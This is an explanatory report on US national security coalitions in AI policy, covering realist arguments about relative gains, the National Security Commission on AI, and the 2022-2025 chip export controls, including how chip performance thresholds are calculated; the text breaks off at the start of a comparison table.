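# National security coalitions and their view of AI as competition between states

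## Who the national security actors are and what they argue

The national security coalition in artificial intelligence (AI) policy is a loose grouping of officials, legislators, think tanks and companies who judge AI policy first by its effect on their state's power relative to rivals. Most are American, and the rival they have in mind is nearly always China. They have worked mainly through export controls, which ban the export of listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a government licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most powerful AI chips, using performance thresholds to decide which ones need a licence.

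The governance-focused coalition, which shares some members with the national security coalition, judges AI policy first by whether it reduces harm from AI systems through rules, testing, liability or international agreement. Its members often support the same chip controls as the national security coalition, but for different reasons, and they often disagree with it about domestic regulation.

### The argument and its premises

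No single document sets out the national security case, and its advocates would word it differently. Most versions come down to this:

1. AI will add greatly to the economic and military power of the states that lead in it.
2. Power matters relative to rivals, so a gain that a rival matches or exceeds adds nothing to a state's security.
3. Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, is the input that one state can most easily deny to another.
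4. A state should therefore extend its own lead and slow its rival's progress.

The claim about AI and power is a forecast, and people who accept it disagree about how much AI will affect power and how soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strong version of the claim in a widely read memo of June 2024, arguing that breakthroughs within a few years could upend the global balance of power. A milder version assumes only steady improvement in weapons, intelligence work and industrial productivity. The phrase "AI arms race" doesn't fit the milder version well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

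The policy depends most on the claim about compute, which has two parts. The first is that compute largely determines what an AI system can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for handling advanced AI as a security problem, calls compute the dominant factor in AI performance and recommends that governments treat advanced chips the way they treat enriched uranium. The second is that a government can stop others from getting compute. Unlike algorithms, which can be emailed, chips are physical objects that have to be carried across a border. Making them also requires specialised tools from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

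Either part of the argument could be wrong on its own. A laboratory might learn to do more with fewer chips, or a buyer might find a way round the ban. Some Chinese firms already use remote access, renting computing power from overseas data centres instead of buying the chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that controls limit what "rogue actors" can do, but a state with its own chip industry is harder to limit this way.

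The conclusion also depends on controls harming the rival more than the country imposing them, a premise its advocates do not always state. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, disputes this. He argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the Chinese technology company, a protected home market in which to grow. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece otherwise critical of Huang, calls this the strongest argument that the China hawks (advocates of a tough line on Beijing) still have to answer.

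People who accept the whole argument can still emphasise different halves of its conclusion. Hausenloy (2025), an independent AI policy researcher, distinguishes hawks who want to "Accelerate America" from hawks who want to "Obstruct China". The accelerators would speed up permits, remove regulation and, at the extreme, run a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligent AI. The obstructors would restrict exports of hardware and knowledge, keep model weights (the trained parameters of an AI system) private and build the state's capacity to test systems for security risks. Hausenloy thinks officials who are more afraid of advanced AI itself lean more towards obstruction. This is one observer's judgement, not a survey, but it would explain why the governance-focused coalition finds some hawks much easier to work with than others.

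### Realism, relative gains and the security dilemma

The premise that power matters relative to rivals has a long history in realism, a school of international relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, realists stress competition in world politics and see states as the main actors, which look after their own security and struggle for power. Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its modern form in 1979. He started from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. Each state must therefore fend for itself, which limits cooperation because a state cannot be certain what others intend and fears that they will gain more from a deal than it does and leave it dependent on them.

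The problem of relative gains is that a country may reject a deal that benefits it because it fears the other country will benefit more. Suppose a chip sale adds 3 units of power to the seller's country, through revenue that pays for research, and 5 units to the buyer's. Both countries gain, but the seller's country loses 2 units relative to the buyer's. A government that looks only at this gap will block the sale, even though the sale would make its country richer. If both governments look only at the gap, the game is zero-sum and there is no deal that both would accept.

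Scholars have long disputed how often states behave like this. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist position against the liberal institutionalists, who hold that international institutions can help states cooperate despite anarchy. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* accepts that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but finds that it matters much less among more than two. By that reasoning, the case for denying chips is strongest if only the United States and China are competing, and somewhat weaker if the Gulf states, India or Europe count as competitors in their own right.

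The security dilemma supports the coalition's premise about relative power but undermines its case for slowing China's progress. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, wrote that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. In his example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended. A rival's power is therefore a concern even when the rival means no harm. But slowing China's progress also makes China less safe, and China can respond.

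Several writers on AI use this point to argue that a state should not race ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American project to build superintelligence would threaten to undermine Chinese security permanently, which would give China reason to steal the results or attack the project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Both arguments are about incentives and do not show what China would do.

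Jervis argues that the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A state that could survive being exploited in this way can wait and see. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about AI is likewise about whether a country could survive a rival's lead. Jervis also reproduces a 1903 British army memo about a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author considered what would follow if Britain built the line, if Russia built one, and if both did, but not if neither did. Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. The four-step argument for denying chips to China, at least in its bare form, also leaves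 out the possibility that neither side goes ahead.

### The two coalitions' members

Inside government, the officials who coordinate defence and intelligence policy have made the case most visibly. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, warned shortly before leaving office in January 2025 that the next few years would determine "whether China or America prevails in the AI arms race". He said in the same sentence that they would also determine whether AI leads to catastrophe, so he is hard to place in a single coalition. Hausenloy describes his Republican successor, Mike Waltz, as a traditional China hawk. In Congress, the coalition works largely through the committees on China and on foreign affairs; John Moolenaar, a Republican, chairs the House China committee. Outside government, the actors include security think tanks such as RAND, which has long ties to the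 US military, and defence technology firms such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the US armed forces. These firms have a commercial interest in faster military adoption of AI. Among the AI laboratories, Hausenloy names Anthropic as an ally of the hawks, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly for American leadership in AI even where that requires export controls.

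The governance-focused coalition has a similar range of members. Its officials include Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop one of the main methods for training AI systems on human preferences and became head of safety at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its legislators include Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly. Its research and campaign groups include the Center for AI Safety, which published a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has moved more than $530 million to work on risks from advanced AI since 2016, according to Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds. The coalition also includes Anthropic, which seven senior OpenAI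 staff founded in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough.

Members of the governance-focused coalition disagree about which harms to prioritize. Researchers on bias and discrimination, such as those around the AI Now Institute, have objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI systems already cause. But the coalition's members share a starting question that differs from that of the national security actors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the side most worried about catastrophe, examines how countries could avoid a regulatory race to the bottom and coordinate to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also discusses China, partly as a state that might sabotage American projects.

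Bores is the clearest example of the overlap. He recently co-founded an advocacy group that wants both stronger AI regulation and export restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. A hawk could agree with him on restricting chip exports but disagree with him on everything else, including AI regulation.

### How a chip export licence works

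A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. *Part 750*, the Bureau's regulation for this process, requires officials to examine the item, its intended use and the reliability of every party to the deal. Within 9 days of registering an application, the Bureau must approve it, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it, ask for missing information, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial; a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a review board that the Commerce Secretary chairs,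 and finally to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, not counting several kinds of delay, such as a check on the buyer.

The process is less orderly in practice. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that in fiscal 2023 the Bureau handled nearly 38,000 applications for goods of all kinds, approved 85% of them and took 38 days on average, but that later applicants waited about twice as long. The outlet also reported that officials suspended all licence processing for some months early in 2025. A Bureau official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving 'Many' Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024) said that disputes between departments had overwhelmed the Operating Committee since the Bureau updated its chip rules in October 2023. *Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability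 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the reviewing departments lack ready access to all the relevant information, and that the Bureau sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. The division that reviews licences had 217 staff in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024.

The Bureau also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. These licences are usually refused. The Commerce Department can allow or block sales of advanced chips without a vote in Congress, so a new president, or a sitting president who changes position, can reverse the policy quickly.

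### Control, diffusion and leverage

Many countries besides China want chips, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India. Sam Winter-Levy's 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, sorts the American debate about chip exports to these countries into three strategies. The study draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and policymakers in the United States and abroad.

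Under a strategy of control, the most advanced AI technology stays within a small group of trusted states. That group would include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would leave out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE. Supporters fear that a host government could steal model weights from a data centre on its soil, or seize the data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also want to preserve lead time over China. Some add that a race among four or five powers would leave each of them less room for testing and safeguards than a race between two. This safety argument appeals to the governance-focused coalition as much as to the hawks.

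Supporters of diffusion want American AI technology sold widely so that other countries come to depend on it. Winter-Levy says they are mainly in business, at companies such as Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They point out that US controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow, and that a country refused American chips can turn to Chinese partners. Saudi Arabia, facing limits on its chip purchases, invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

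A strategy of leverage attaches conditions to chip access. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would use chip licences to obtain safety and security commitments, such as incident reporting and protection of model weights. Others would ask for diplomatic favours, such as dropping Huawei equipment or cancelling joint exercises with China. Such bargains take time and can offend the governments involved. One industry source told Winter-Levy that national chip quotas would work as a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusts each government.

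Whether people favour control or diffusion often depends on how fast they expect AI to progress. If a sudden breakthrough is two years away and will put whoever has it far ahead of everyone else, holding a rival back by even one year may be worth a great deal of lost trade. If AI spreads through economies and armies over decades, as electricity did, a year's delay achieves little, and the advantage goes to the countries that adopt it most widely. The scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have argued that general-purpose technologies usually changed the balance of power in this slower way. Two people can therefore want the same thing for the United States, agree about China, and still disagree about whether to allow a shipment of chips. Winter-Levy calls the categories crude, and the link to expected speed has exceptions. A chip company, for example, has reasons to favour diffusion however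 fast it expects AI to progress.

### Whether the hawks are one group

Justen leaves China hawks off the list of AI "tribes", arguing that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China" and that people use the phrase to justify contradictory policies. Advocates of AI safety say regulation will help to beat China by building trust and speeding adoption, while OpenAI and the technology investors around President Donald Trump say leaving companies alone will do it. Traditional hawks would deny China advanced chips in order to win, while those investors would sell chips liberally for the same reason.

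Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* finds similar confusion on the American right, where people who talk of a race have four different ideas of victory: military supremacy through a government-led project, a technological lead that extracts concessions from other states, growth through exports, and a world that runs on cheap American models and absorbs American values with them. The Biden administration's limits on the global spread of AI chips fitted the second idea. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also said he was winning the race when he abandoned those limits.

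The objection succeeds against the slogan. It is weaker against a definition of the coalition based on what its members judge first, because people can share a standard and disagree about what meets it. An official who wants to sell chips to keep Huawei small may be applying the same test as one who wants to ban the sale. But if members agree only on the test, identifying them as a coalition would help little in predicting policy, so it matters whether they also act together.

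Votes are the best evidence of coherence, since legislators take a political risk when they vote against a president or a large company. If legislators of both parties who invoke China voted the same way on chip sales, chipmaking tools and remote access, that would suggest a coherent coalition. The committee votes of 2026 allow a partial check. Joint letters are weaker evidence, because signing one carries little risk and a letter usually covers one narrow question. Shared positions are stronger evidence the further they extend beyond chips, for example to the open release of model weights or domestic security testing. Evidence against coherence would include hawks who agree on chips but disagree on everything else, or companies whose view of the national interest follows their sales.

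Republicans have recently been inconsistent on chip sales to China. According to The Business Times, a measure to give American chip buyers priority was dropped from the annual defence bill late in 2025. Weeks later the administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and most Republicans stayed quiet. In November 2026, after press reports linked Huang to a suspected Chinese spy, Republican leaders in both chambers were predicting new restrictions. Many Republicans may have held the same view throughout, but few had been willing to defend it against their own president a year earlier.

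## How AI became a national security question, 2017 to 2021

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Twelve days later DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published *Full Translation* (2017), which let American officials read the plan in English.

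Each of the plan's three stages had targets for the size of the AI industry and of the industries that use or supply it. A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Make major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some technologies | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
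| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council justified the plan partly by what other governments were doing. It wrote that developed countries were already treating AI as a way to protect their security and were trying to seize the initiative, so China needed its own "first-mover advantage". American officials were soon making the same argument about China. The Council also acknowledged that although China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents, it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed.

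Many in Washington took the plan as evidence that China meant to overtake the United States by a fixed date. A federal commission on AI told Congress in 2021 that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans" (The Washington Times, 2021). The plan gave some grounds for alarm, since it called for civilian and military researchers to share their results and facilities. But it was less of a top-down command than many Americans supposed. Its translators described it as aspirational, and it gave companies the primary role in choosing which technologies to pursue. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

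### Inventing first or adopting widely

Both the State Council and the Americans who worried about its plan tended to assume that the country that develops AI first will gain the most power from it. Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the most important technologies spread through many ordinary industries over decades, and that the country that adopted them most widely gained the most, even if someone else had invented them. He rejects the view that a country rises by dominating a new industry early, while profits are high and competitors are few.

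One of Ding's cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States became the leading economic power. Germany was ahead in the most scientific of the new industries, and its chemical firms dominated the world market for synthetic dyes, but dyes affected only a small part of the economy. American manufacturers used machine tools to make interchangeable parts in one industry after another, including firearms, sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Ding gives less credit to inventors than to the many ordinary mechanical engineers whom American schools and institutes trained.

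His argument rests on a handful of industrial revolutions and concerns economic power over decades. It applies less to a sudden military advantage. German chemistry is an awkward example for it. Germany's lead in chemistry did not make it the leading economy, but it helped the country keep fighting in the First World War, when the British blockade cut off Chilean nitrates and German factories used synthetic ammonia to make explosives.

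The State Council's plan also called for using AI in factories, hospitals and city government, and its 2030 target for related industries was ten times its target for the AI industry itself. If Ding is right, these adoption goals deserved more American attention than the ambition to lead the world in innovation.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, through the NDAA, the annual defence policy law. Its mandate, quoted in the *Preface* to its final report, was to recommend how to advance AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". Congress also asked for advice on research, the workforce, international cooperation, ethics and the risks of military use. The commission issued its first report in July 2019 and its final report in March 2021, and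 closed that October.

Congressional committees and their leaders, from both parties, nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, and cabinet secretaries nominated the other three, according to NSCAI's published list. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was his deputy. The members included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud computing business; and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. Another member, Jason Matheny, had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that later did much to draw officials' attention to chips.

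EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for more oversight and testing of AI, objected that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts and stood to profit from the commission's advice. Schmidt's own investments drew particular criticism. While he was chair, he and organisations linked to him invested in AI companies more than 50 times, according to a CNBC investigation that Fudzilla summarised. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rules. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reported that he was pursuing business connections with Chinese AI while warning Americans about it.

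These interests matter more for some of the commission's recommendations than for others. A company that sells cloud computing gains when the government buys more AI or pays for researchers' computing time. It gains much less from keeping chipmaking tools out of China, and none of the commissioners came from a company that mainly made chips. Schmidt's Chinese connections, if anything, gave him a reason to play down the threat.

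The commissioners reached their conclusions by consensus. NSCAI's *The Final Report* opens by finding that the US government "is not prepared to defend the United States in the coming AI era". Defense One (2021) reported that Work warned the American military could lose its technical advantage within a decade unless it adopted AI faster, and that Schmidt said China was catching up. Both men made these forecasts while asking for funding and urgent action.

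### Whether it was an arms race

By this time many people were calling the competition an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, two rivals build up comparable weapons in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Critics of the phrase object that AI fits this pattern badly because it is a general-purpose technology. The same image recognition methods can sort holiday photographs, read medical scans and pick out tanks. Companies looking for customers do much of the development, and a better translation app in one country doesn't make another country less safe.

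The commissioners accepted much of this. They wrote in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* that AI was unlike a stealth bomber or the space race, and borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields". The researcher Ben Buchanan observed in a 2020 CSET article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, that talk of an arms race often outpaced the technology, but that both governments were coming to see AI as a zero-sum game.

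People who defend the phrase "AI arms race" reply that armed forces can still race for particular uses of AI, such as autonomous drones, software that finds targets, or hacking tools. A general who learns that a rival has such drones will want them too, or a defence against them. This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower claim than the phrase makes. Two governments in a drone race could agree to limit drones, but if they think they are in an arms race over AI as a whole, each will treat the other's commercial progress as a military threat. Formal models of races also suggest that competitors who fear losing may cut back on safety.

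The hawks' best answer is that nobody can separate the military race from the civilian one. A data centre that trains a medical model this month can train a targeting model the next, and a chip exporter can't easily tell which it will be. This justifies treating the chips as sensitive, but not treating all AI as a weapon.

### What the commission recommended

The final report ran to about 750 pages and included draft legislation. Its largest request was for research money. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* asked the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026, close to what it spent on biomedical research. The government had spent just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020. The commissioners also wanted a new National Technology Foundation to turn science into working engineering, three times as many national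 AI research institutes, and shared computing facilities for researchers outside the big companies. For the Defense Department, they proposed $8 billion a year for AI research by 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics.

On chips, the commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries and to rebuild its domestic manufacturing. A generation is roughly one advance in manufacturing technology that fits more transistors into the same space. Work thought the country was already two generations ahead but that this lead depended on Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips and lies about 110 miles from the Chinese coast. In remarks reproduced by WestExec, a consulting firm, he said the United States might fall two generations behind if China absorbed Taiwan.

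The commissioners treated export controls as secondary. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* calls the ability to out-innovate competitors the dominant part of any strategy for leadership. But it also endorses using controls to slow a rival's attempts to build its own industries, a broader aim than the older one of denying it particular military goods. The main target was lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The commission wanted the Netherlands and Japan, which make the leading machines, to join the United States in denying by default any application to export advanced ones to China. The United States had already persuaded the Dutch in 2019 to hold back the most advanced type.

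For AI chips themselves, the commission asked only for reporting requirements and controls on particular uses, to prevent American chips from contributing to human rights violations. It proposed nothing like the broad performance thresholds that the government imposed 19 months later. The commissioners also doubted that officials could run an ambitious system of controls. A 2018 law had required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed new controls, and more than two years later the department had not identified any.

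NSCAI's proposals on talent were more open to Chinese researchers than the later image of hawks as people who want to shut China out would suggest. *The Talent Competition* proposed giving permanent residence (green cards) to foreign students who earned science or engineering doctorates at American universities, and doubling the 140,000 employment-based green cards available each year. It also recommended a second National Defense Education Act to pay for schooling in mathematics and computing. Congress had passed the first in response to Sputnik. The commission wanted tighter vetting of researchers with ties to foreign militaries, but it welcomed Chinese doctoral students in general, noting that 85% to 90% of them stayed in the United States after graduating.

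The commission hoped to build an Emerging Technology Coalition with allies. NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order* proposed seven areas of work for the coalition, including technical standards, joint research, data-sharing, talent and export controls. A related programme would pay for alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure in poorer countries. The commission also proposed an international AI research institute in the United States.

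Some of the report would have suited the governance-focused coalition. It had chapters on testing AI systems before use, on civil liberties, and on reducing the risks of autonomous weapons, including through talks with competitors. It justified testing mostly on the grounds that soldiers and officials won't, and shouldn't, use systems they have no reason to trust. Someone mainly concerned about harm to the public would want many of the same tests, but would also want them for products the government never buys.

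### What became of the recommendations

Congress adopted some of the commission's early proposals in the NDAA for fiscal 2021, before the final report appeared. That law also set up a National AI Initiative to coordinate federal research. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, praised the commission's "very concrete, strategic plan for US technology policy" in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (Simonite, 2021).

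The commission's push to rebuild chipmaking also succeeded when the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidised American chip factories. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* credits Schmidt and his associates with a major role in shaping the law and notes that his investments could benefit from it. The group criticises Schmidt and may overstate his influence, since chip companies also lobbied for the subsidies and a global chip shortage had alarmed Congress.

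The government did not provide most of the research money the commission wanted. Federal spending on non-defence AI research reached about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, roughly a fifth of the commission's $16 billion target for that year. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, found that Congress had given the main science agencies well below what the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act authorised. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, but the commission had wanted public money because companies were concentrating on a narrow range of commercially promising methods. Instead of creating the proposed National Technology Foundation, Congress gave the existing National Science Foundation a technology directorate. The act also did not change the limit on green cards.

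Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021 to carry on the commission's work. EPIC calls it a privatised successor to the commission. Like the commission, it publishes detailed plans for government, but Congress doesn't choose its members or set its questions. SCSP has described chips, 5G wireless networks and AI as three "battlegrounds" on which the United States nearly lost its position without noticing. Its *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023) argues that steady improvement in chips is breaking down as manufacturers reach the limits of physics, so the country can't count on keeping its lead. SCSP also brings officials and companies together, including at a large AI exhibition it held in Washington in June 2025, when government agencies were eager to buy from AI companies (Fortune, 2025).

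### The AI triad

The commission's report listed six things that AI requires: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. Buchanan's 2020 CSET paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, gave policymakers a shorter list, summarizing modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Data provides the examples, an algorithm specifies how the system should adjust itself to fit them, and computing power carries out the adjustments, which can require an enormous number of calculations.

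Data, algorithms and computing power each suggest a different policy. Data and algorithms are unpromising targets for a government that wants to hold back a rival. China has a very large online population and can collect its own data. Algorithms are hard to contain because researchers publish their methods and take what they know from one employer to the next. Computing power was a more promising target because the United States and its allies led in advanced electronics manufacturing and China lagged, as the State Council had admitted in 2017. Buchanan thought American policymakers paid too much attention to data and algorithms and too little to this advantage.

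The triad made chips look like the obvious place to intervene, but it does not show how far one ingredient can substitute for another, such as better algorithms for missing chips. It also omits two items on the commission's list, applications and integration, which matter most in Ding's account of how technology brings power. Chips are relevant to both, since a country needs them to run AI systems for millions of users as well as to train them. But a rival that can't train the best models might still gain a great deal by using slightly worse ones across its economy.

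Buchanan joined the Biden White House in 2021. In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled that he arrived believing computing power was central to AI but could not prove it. He thinks events have since proved him right.

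## Controls on advanced chips, October 2022 to January 2025

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, acting on the belief that limiting access to computing power was the best way to hold China back. The department widened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it announced limits on chip sales to most of the rest of the world.

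### From a fixed distance to the largest possible lead

Three weeks before the first rule, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that it was no longer enough to follow the old "sliding scale" policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. For technologies as foundational as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He was speaking at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the successor to the commission that had asked for a two-generation lead 18 months earlier.

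Under a sliding scale, the limit on what China can buy rises as American technology improves. Suppose the best American chip doubles in performance every two years, and the United States sells China whatever was best four years ago. The chips China buys are then always a quarter as fast as the best, but they keep improving. If the United States fixes the limit at today's best chip and never raises it, the best American chip will be twice as fast as China's after two years, four times as fast after four and sixteen times as fast after eight, unless China learns to make better chips itself. The American rules set a fixed limit, and their main performance threshold was the same in January 2025 as in October 2022, although chips had become several times faster.

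Sullivan also thought controls could be used more aggressively, to harm an adversary and wear down its forces over time as well as to deny it particular goods. He cited the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. But Russia was a relatively easy target, because it had only a small chip industry and many countries had joined the restrictions. Its use of dishwasher chips also suggests that it could still get some chips.

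Officials have not always agreed that the point was to stay ahead. A commenter on the Commerce Department's first rule quoted Sullivan's speech and objected that the United States would struggle to keep a large lead if it alienated its allies. In reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described the controls as consistent with Sullivan's policy, but justified them by the threat from China's military and its human rights violations. According to Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the Bureau, has said that the controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance.

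### "Small yard, high fence"

In speeches that autumn, Sullivan called the policy "small yard, high fence". The government would strictly guard the few technologies that mattered most to national security and leave other trade with China alone. This was partly meant to reassure companies and allies. The Bureau made the same promise by repeatedly describing its controls as "focused".

Triolo, a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China and technology, argues that the yard soon became very large. Officials described computing, biotechnology and clean energy, whose supply chains run through much of the economy, as matters of national security. He also objects to how the government defined "advanced". The October 2022 rule covered factories making logic chips with the 16- or 14-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology, when the leading companies had already moved on to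 7 and 5. He reports that the government has added more than a thousand Chinese firms to the Entity List since 2022.

His complaint is partly right. In the September speech Sullivan called leadership in all three fields "a national security imperative", but he applied the goal of the largest possible lead to a narrower group of technologies. The main rules of this period covered chips, the tools and memory needed to make them, and eventually AI models, but not wind turbines. Some of the growth in controls came from enforcing the original aim, since Nvidia kept designing products that fell just outside the rules. But the government also chose to extend the controls to many more countries and companies. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead has no obvious stopping point, because there is always another supplier or slightly older chip that would help the rival.

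### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China any chip that met two conditions at once:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more; and
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

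The Bureau would refuse these licences by default. Both conditions reflect how companies train large AI models. The companies divide the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow connections is less useful. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, it also spared some chips with ordinary commercial uses.

Most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, come from factories in Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply. The Bureau extended its reach through "foreign direct product" rules. These cover goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with that technology. Since leading chip factories depend on American tools and software, a Taiwanese manufacturer could not simply supply China in Nvidia's place. A stricter version applied to 28 Chinese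 organisations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres, military universities and the surveillance companies SenseTime, Megvii and Dahua.

The rule also tried to stop China from making such chips itself. It required a licence for any item under American jurisdiction that an exporter knew would go to a Chinese factory making:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with a three-dimensional transistor design;
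- flash memory with 128 layers or more; or
- working memory (DRAM) with an 18-nanometre half-pitch or less, a measure of how closely its circuits are packed.

Exporters of chipmaking equipment also needed a licence if they did not know what a Chinese factory made. Americans needed one to service foreign equipment in the most advanced factories. The Bureau based the restriction on servicing on a law about support for weapons of mass destruction. It argued that advanced chips could contribute to nuclear and missile programmes, and that China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the military made the chips' final use hard to trace.

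The restriction on tools took effect the day the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it, and the rest took effect within two weeks. Companies complained that they had no time to prepare. The Bureau answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the equipment and components it was trying to deny them.

### Calculating a chip's performance

Since 2023 the rules have called the 4,800 measure total processing performance, or TPP. For an ordinary AI chip, the calculation is:

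TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so multiplying by the bit length allows a fair comparison between chips that work at different levels of precision. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a score of 4,800. If a chip's score varies with precision, the highest score counts.

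The full definition counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Manufacturers count the same way, so their published figures need no adjustment. The right figure is the "dense" one, which excludes the speed gained by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. Skipping them can double the advertised speed.

The table applies this to three Nvidia chips. The A100 came out in 2020. The H200 is later and much faster, and the H20 is a slower version of the H200 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule.

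| Chip | Trillions of operations per second (16-bit, dense) | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
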